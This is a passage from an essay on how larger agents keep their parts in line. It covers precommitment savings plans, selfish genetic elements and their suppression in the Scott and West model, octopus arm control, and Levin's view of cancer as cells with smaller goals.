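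Thaler and Benartzi (2004) used this idea in *Save More Tomorrow*, a pension plan in which employees agree to save part of their future pay rises. In its first trial, 78 percent of the employees offered the plan joined, most of whom had just declined advice to save more immediately. Over the next 40 months, their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay. The firm didn't assign employees to the plan at random, so these figures don't measure its effect precisely. Members could leave whenever they liked, so the later doers had the right to cancel the rule, but cancelling took some effort and their pay had never fallen. After four pay rises, 80 percent of members were still in the plan.

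An early decision may achieve little when resisting it later takes no effort. When Hyndman and Bisin let participants set their own deadlines in advance, nearly all did, but many of them then didn't do the work. Their long-term motive had led them to set the deadlines, but they still had to act on it when it was time to work.

The model can also accommodate the critics' reply that friends and advertising keep reviving the wish to drink and that drinking can become part of someone's identity. A doer that cares only about tonight's party has no reason to oppose a rule about next month, but a man who thinks of himself as the life of the party does, because he wants to be that man next month too. His wish to drink has something like its own planner, so both sides care about the future and neither has the advantage that the original argument relied on. The side that wants to drink will resist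 a delayed rule as soon as someone proposes it, and bargaining may work better than waiting until that side is not paying attention.

### The parliament of genes

An animal's genes are in an unusually good position to cooperate, because most of them have the same chance of reaching each of its offspring and so do best if the animal has many. But some DNA, known as selfish genetic elements, increases its own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if this harms the organism (Ågren and Clark, 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) note in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* that biologists once considered these elements oddities but now find them throughout the tree of life.

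In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* disrupts a male's production of sperm that carry a Y. A father passes his X only to his daughters, so *Dox* spreads when he has mostly daughters. The fly's other genes generally do worse, because sons leave more offspring than daughters when females are common. Another gene, *nmy*, produces RNA that leads the cell to destroy the messenger RNA *Dox* needs to work. Flies with a functioning *nmy* have roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters.

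In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, where a majority with a common interest can stop a small group, or cabal. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, worked out when this should happen. They consider a gene that distorts some trait by an amount k. An animal with one copy passes the gene to a fraction (1 + t)/2 of its offspring instead of the usual half, but loses a fraction c of its offspring because of the distortion. Both t and c grow with k. The distorter spreads from rarity if

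c < t(1 − c),

which means that it gains more offspring through its unfair advantage than it loses through harm to the animal. A gene elsewhere can switch the distorter off at a cost of s, which an animal pays only if it carries the distorter. This suppressor spreads if

s < c.

With figures like those in some of Scott and West's calculations, a distorter of strength k has a transmission advantage of t = k and reduces the animal's offspring by c = k/2, while suppressing it reduces them by s = 0.1. A weak distorter with k = 0.1 reaches 55 percent of the offspring and reduces their number by 5 percent. Suppressing it would reduce their number by 10 percent, so the distorter stays. A strong distorter with k = 0.6 reaches 80 percent of the offspring and reduces their number by 30 percent, so it spreads quickly at first. Then the suppressor spreads too, the distorter loses its advantage, and natural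 selection removes the distorter.

Weak distorters may not stay weak, because a mutation that makes a distorter stronger spreads as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. With these figures, that holds up to k = 1, far above the threshold of 0.2 at which suppression becomes beneficial. Selection for a stronger distorter therefore leads to the distorter's removal. Scott and West found the same pattern in models of a gene active only when inherited from the mother, a gene that moves between bacteria, and a sex-ratio distorter.

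They also asked what happens if new distorters keep appearing before suppressors do. Let θ be the cabal's share of the genome. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and suppression pays, the average distortion over a long period is about

kθ/(1 − θ).

Scott and West estimate that about 4 percent of the human genome would gain from an excess of daughters. With k = 0.6, the average distortion would be 0.025. A larger genome doesn't change this, because it produces more suppressors as well as more distorters.

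The model explains persuasively why animals usually look well designed despite conflict among their genes, but it assumes that a suppressor that barely reduces fitness can arise. *Ancient gene drives* points to selfish elements that seem to have persisted at stable frequencies in the wild, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of years. Some of these may lie outside the model, which covers only elements that spread by distorting a trait. It would also be misleading to call the outcome a decision by the parliament. Like a thermostat, *nmy* isn't an agent, because it doesn't adjust its own behaviour to a new situation, and the adjustment happens in the population over generations.

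### How an octopus controls its arms

An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, about two thirds of them in its arms. In *Control of Octopus Arm Extension by a Peripheral Motor Program* (2001), Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues cut an arm's connection to the brain, then stimulated the arm's nerve cord or touched its skin. The arm extended almost as it does in an intact animal, with a bend travelling from its base towards its tip. The brain can therefore start an extension and leave the control of each muscle to the arm.

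The brain can still direct an arm to a particular place. In *Octopus vulgaris Uses Visual Information to Determine the Location of Its Arm*, Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011) built a transparent maze that an octopus could enter with only one arm. Food was in one of three compartments, which the animal could identify by a visual marker. The path led out of the water, so the arm couldn't follow the taste of the food. Most of the animals learned to send the arm to the marked compartment. The eyes send their signals to the brain, so the arm could not have found the right compartment without the brain's help.

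An experiment on octopus suckers comes closer to showing an override. Suckers stick to almost anything they touch, so an octopus's arms could easily tangle. *Self-Recognition Mechanism between Skin and Suckers Prevents Octopus Arms from Interfering with Each Other* (Nesher, Levy and colleagues, 2014) reports that freshly amputated arms gripped other objects but never octopus skin, because a chemical in the skin prevents the suckers from attaching. But living octopuses sometimes grabbed amputated arms by the skin, and they treated other octopuses' arms as food more often than their own. Nesher and colleagues infer that the brain can override the local restraint.

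This arrangement is attractive for any larger agent because a simple local rule prevents most conflicts without involving the centre, which steps in when it has information the arm lacks, such as whose arm it is. But it doesn't address the conflicting goals that a firm also has to manage. The arms have local autonomy and information, but nothing suggests that their goals conflict with the octopus's. An arm can leave descendants only through the octopus, so there has been little selection for conflicting goals.

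### Cancer as a smaller self

Body cells are in a similar position to the arms, but they sometimes break away. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, describes cancer in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) as a change in the size of cells' goals. He measures an agent by how far its goals extend in space and time. A single-celled organism tries to keep its own chemistry in order and to multiply. Cells in a body exchange electrical and chemical signals, partly through channels called gap junctions, and together they can pursue much larger goals, such as building a limb and stopping when it is finished. Levin thinks a cell that loses touch with its neighbours returns to the goals of its single-celled ancestors and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. On this account, a cancer cell has a smaller self than a healthy cell but is no more selfish.

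The best evidence comes from tadpoles. Chernet and Levin (2013), in *Transmembrane Voltage Potential Is an Essential Cellular Parameter for the Detection and Control of Tumor Development in a Xenopus Model*, gave frog embryos genes that cause tumours. The cells that later formed tumour-like growths had an abnormal voltage across their membranes before the growths were visible. When the researchers added ion channels that restored a normal voltage, significantly fewer growths formed, although the cells still had the harmful genes. In other work, Levin's group changed the voltage of certain cells in tadpoles without adding any cancer gene, and the animals' pigment cells spread through the body like a melanoma.

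These results show that signals from outside a cell's genes can help to cause or prevent tumour-like behaviour. The experiments were done in frogs, and the treatment reduced the number of growths without eliminating them. The results also don't show that cells have goals. Chernet and Levin traced the effect of voltage to a protein that carries butyrate into the cell, where butyrate can change which genes are active. A critic can accept that whole explanation and conclude that a "smaller self" adds nothing to it.

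Levin defends goal language on the grounds that it suggests different experiments. If we think of a tumour as cells that have lost touch with a larger project, we will try to reconnect them instead of killing them as we would damaged cells. This is a fair defence by Dennett's standard, which requires only that the supposition be useful. Kenton and colleagues' stricter test requires knowing whether the cells would change their behaviour if it had different effects, and the tadpole experiments didn't examine that. Natural selection among cells also explains much of the same behaviour. Cells that divide faster leave more descendants in the body, so selection favours fast division, whatever any cell is trying to do. Selection also explains why tumours often become resistant to drugs, which Levin's account by itself doesn't predict.

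### Blocking, rewards and shared fate

Locked savings accounts and *nmy* work by blocking. The account holder may still want the money, and *Dox* would still spread if *nmy* stopped working, so the block has to stay in place. The smokers' deposits and the student's guilt work by changing the rewards. They leave the choice open, so they fail whenever the temptation is stronger than the penalty. The octopus mostly needs neither method, because its arms survive only if it does.

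Shared fate takes the least effort of the three methods, since it gives a part no reason to resist and nobody has to watch it. The other two matter most where the parts don't fully share a fate. *Dox* can do well while the fly's other genes do badly. A tumour's cells can multiply for years inside a body they will eventually kill, even though they usually die with it. A few cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils survive by spreading from one animal to another. A doer is unaffected by anything that happens after its own week. Firms try to create shared fate through profit-sharing, but Shefrin and Thaler observe that each employee's share of any extra profit is usually tiny, and suspect that such schemes work mainly by changing how employees think about the firm.

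One critic uses these differences to object to the scale-free theory that Ngo wants. The critic expects any simple version of it to miss much of what we care about, because selection acts differently at each scale. On this view, agents plan about as far ahead as the time it takes selection to replace them, so companies can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt them within ten years. Agents also cooperate about as widely as selection groups them together, which is why the ants in a colony work for each other. The critic adds that even this doesn't explain how millions of people can work together to build a country, and thinks a theory that explains it must also describe how sufficiently intelligent creatures generalise their values.

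Some results carry over from one scale to another. A suppressor spreads when a distorter does more harm than silencing it would, and a head office with formal authority over a division steps in when it would gain more than it would lose by reversing a decision. But natural selection has no foresight, so distorters evolve past this threshold, whereas a division manager can anticipate it and stay below it. If head office would lose 5 by stopping her, she can keep the harm she does at 4.9 and continue for years, and so can every other manager. Scott and West's model gives good reason to expect that a genome will suppress its most harmful distorters, but much less reason to expect the same control over parts that know where the threshold is.
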